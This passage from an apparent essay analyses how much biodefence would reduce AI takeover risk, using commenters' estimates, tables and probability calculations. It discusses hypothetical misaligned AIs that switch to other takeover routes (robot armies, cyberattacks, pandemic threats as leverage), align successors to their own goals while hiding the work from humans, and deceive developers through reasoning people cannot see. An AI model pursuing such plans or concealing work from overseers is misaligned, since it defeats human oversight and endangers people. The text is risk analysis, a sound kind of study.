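The same commenter objected more generally that an early AI blocked from the biological route could still try its next-best strategy with the abilities it already had, even if, for the reasons Larsen gave, it couldn't improve itself. The commenter therefore argued that if biology accounts for half of the early risk, closing that route should remove less than half.

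That is correct, and Larsen's multiplication leaves it out. He takes the third of early attempts that use biology and removes all of them, which assumes an offset of zero. For an AI that always tries again, the offset is its chance of success on the best remaining route divided by its chance on the blocked one. Suppose an early AI would have had a 50% chance of taking over by means of a pandemic:

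| Chance of success on the next-best route | Offset | Points of risk that biodefence removes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5.8 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| 45% | 0.9 | 0.6 |

These figures exclude the risk of takeover by a later AI. If 40% of the benefit were lost to other early routes and later AIs cancelled 70% of the rest, biodefence would lower the risk of takeover by only about one percentage point.

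The middle row may be the most realistic for an AI below the level of TED-AI. Such an AI probably has few routes that could work, so its second choice could be much worse than its first. It would also have to weigh the consequences of being caught, as in Buterin's argument about deterrence. A superintelligence would be more likely to have a second route almost as good as the first, but Larsen's calculation of 5.8 points covers only earlier AIs.

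Biological weapons might also be part of other routes. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, discusses several takeover methods in the podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023). They include cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, robot armies, offers of technology to countries that cooperate, and the use of biological weapons to threaten mutually assured destruction. An AI might threaten a pandemic to hold off the world's armies while it built robots, without releasing a virus.

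Biodefence would then make the robot route harder too. Suppose that route had a 45% chance of success with the threat and 20% without it. If biodefence stopped pandemics but left the threat believable, the offset would be 0.9. But people with good defences would have little reason to give in to the threat, so the offset would be 0.4. How much biodefence achieves therefore depends partly on how many of an AI's other plans need a biological weapon.

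### Whether an AI could align its successors

An AI that could make sure its successors shared its goals could wait until it had a better route than a pandemic. One person who replied to Larsen guessed that AIs would find aligning their successors quite a lot easier than humans find aligning AI.

The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* gives reasons why AIs might be able to align their successors. Each generation would only have to align a slightly more capable one, never one vastly smarter than itself. AIs might also be better than people at interpreting AI minds, because they could "think" in the same language as the systems they study. The essay treats this as grounds for optimism, since trustworthy AIs could hand over to trustworthy successors. But if the method works for any goals, a misaligned AI could use it to pass the wrong ones on to its successors.

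Someone else in the discussion pointed out that the AI would have to align its successor without humans noticing or understanding, since they might otherwise use the solution themselves or shut the AI down. The reply was that the solution might be useless to people. An AI that passed on its own goals by continuing its training, or by copying itself with one setting changed, would not have discovered how to give an AI *human* goals. The work might not look suspicious either, since AI companies plan to have their AIs build better ones. This seems a good answer for small changes like these, but it works less well if the AI needs a large research project to align its successor.

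Another commenter tried to calculate the AI's chances. Alignment requires some ratio, R, of safety spending to capabilities spending. Nobody knows R, so the commenter gave it a log-uniform distribution from 0.01 to 10, which makes R equally likely to lie between 0.01 and 0.1, 0.1 and 1, or 1 and 10.

Suppose humans always spend 3% on safety, a ratio of 3/97, or about 0.031. A misaligned AI could devote up to 50% to aligning its successor, a ratio of 1. Since the AI is misaligned, the humans evidently spent too little, so R must be above 0.031. The chance that the AI's spending would be enough is then

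P(R ≤ 1 | R ≥ 3/97) = log(97/3) ÷ log(970/3) ≈ 1.51 ÷ 2.51 ≈ 60.2%

The result depends heavily on the top of the range. The AI's chance of success falls to 43% if alignment might need up to 100 times as much spending on safety as on capabilities, but the AI is certain to succeed if alignment never needs more than equal spending. The AI would also have to control half of the research budget, which people would probably notice. If it could secretly use only 10%, its chance would be about 22%. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out any advantage the AI may have over humans at the work itself.

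The commenter suggested that Larsen's 8% might fall in proportion, to about 2–3%. Multiplying 8% by the remaining 39.8% gives about 3.2%, slightly above that range, though the AI's other advantages could lower the figure further.

But this multiplication counts some cases twice, because Larsen had already allowed for AIs that can align their successors. It is fairer to replace his 20% for successors that share the AI's goals with 60.2%. If the remaining cases split as before, with one values handshake for every three failures to reach one, the share of AIs that can do neither falls from 60% to about 30%. If early attempts become rarer in the same proportion, the benefit of biodefence halves, from 5.8 points to 2.9 for early AIs and from about 8 to 4 overall. Easy successor alignment would therefore matter a lot, though somewhat less than the comment suggests.

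### Which assumption matters most

Each row of this table changes one assumption behind the 5.8 points and keeps the others at Larsen's values. The ranges are only illustrative.

| Assumption | Larsen's value | Range | Points of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk from early takeovers | 1/4 | 1/10 to 1/2 | 2.3 to 11.7 |
| Share of early takeovers that use biology | 1/3 | 1/10 to 1/2 | 1.8 to 8.8 |
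| Chance of AI takeover | 70% | 20% to 90% | 1.7 to 7.5 |
| Offset | 0 | 0.9 to 0 | 0.6 to 5.8 |

The offset changes the answer most, by a factor of about ten, while each of the others changes it by a factor of five or less. Its range is wide because people disagree about it widely. The offset would be zero for an AI with only one workable route and close to 1 for an AI with two nearly equal ones.

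The share of risk from early takeovers is probably the next most important estimate, and it could be too high or too low. Redwood Research, which studies how to control misaligned AI, argues in *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* that AIs are more likely to deceive their developers and work against them if they can do more powerful reasoning that humans can't see. If so, early AIs will more often be harmless, and more of the danger will come from later ones, which are harder to stop with any single barrier. But if misaligned AIs find it very difficult to align their successors with their own goals, more of them will need to act early.

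These inputs are one person's judgements about systems that don't exist yet, not data, and multiplying them makes the answer look more precise than it is. Biodefence would remove 0.02 points of risk if all four assumptions were at the least favourable end of their ranges, and 22.5 points if all four were at the most favourable end.

### Other estimates

Ajeya Cotra, another AI risk researcher, thinks biodefence would do less to prevent AI takeover. She puts existential risk at about 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology, though she largely defers to a colleague on the biological figure. She still thinks many people in AI safety should consider moving to biosecurity, because it is more neglected and has more straightforward work to do.

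A commenter asked whether the 1–3% included catastrophes involving AI. Cotra guessed that it included people who use AI to make biological weapons, but not misaligned AIs that use such weapons to take over. Biodefence could also help against those AIs, so she agreed that her comparison was somewhat unfair to biology. She didn't think the distortion was huge, because biological weapons are only one of an AI's paths to takeover.

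Multiplying Cotra's 20–30% by the one-twelfth from Larsen's fractions gives about 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points. With an offset of zero, preventing biological takeovers would therefore roughly double the value of biodefence, which is more than the modest extra credit she describes. With an offset of 0.9, it would add only about 0.2 points, which fits her description much better. The mismatch at zero offset could also arise because Cotra thinks fewer early AIs would choose biology, or because her figure for AI covers other kinds of catastrophe.

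Some biosecurity specialists would put more weight on takeover. They think even exotic germs are unlikely to kill everyone directly, and that most existential biological risk is indirect. A virus might kill so many people that the survivors could never rebuild an industrial civilisation, or an AI might use biological weapons, or the threat of them, to take power. If they are right, an estimate of biological risk that leaves out AI takeover could miss a large part of the risk. But an attacker is also most likely to have another route in takeover cases, so biodefence may not remove all of that part.

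Published estimates of how much biodefence would lower the risk of AI takeover are hard to find. Most people who give a figure are estimating the likelihood of a biological catastrophe, usually one caused by humans. A follow-up comment under Larsen's post suggests about 1% for existential biological risk from humans, and perhaps another 2% for less advanced AIs causing a catastrophe while other AIs are rapidly improving.

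Noahpinion's *Here’s how we’re all going to die* treats humans as a much greater worry. It imagines an angry 16-year-old asking an AI model to design 100 viruses and order them from an unlicensed laboratory. Its offhand guess is that AI-enabled bioterrorism has about a 10% chance of bringing down civilisation. Biodefence could remove nearly all of that risk, because the teenager would have no other way to do comparable damage. But the scenario requires a laboratory willing to send modified viruses to a stranger, and several of the designs would have to work without testing.

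Others think that even much lower estimates of biological risk are too high. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, from a series arguing that leading estimates of existential risk look exaggerated, examines the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of biological risk. If the sceptics are right that a biological catastrophe of this size is very difficult to cause, early AIs would also be less likely to choose that route, and Larsen's estimate of one third would be too high.

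A survey offers a broader range of opinion, though about smaller disasters. MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 researchers about 24 kinds of AI risk, according to Alsumaria's *Experts Puzzled by a Deadly Disease Designed by AI*, an article in Arabic. The respondents gave a 12% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030, defined as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. They gave the same chance of such a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and mass harm. Without efforts to reduce the risks, both figures rose above 20%. Estimates like these can't be used to calculate an offset, because they cover each kind of catastrophe separately and don't measure how much closing off one would raise the chance of another.
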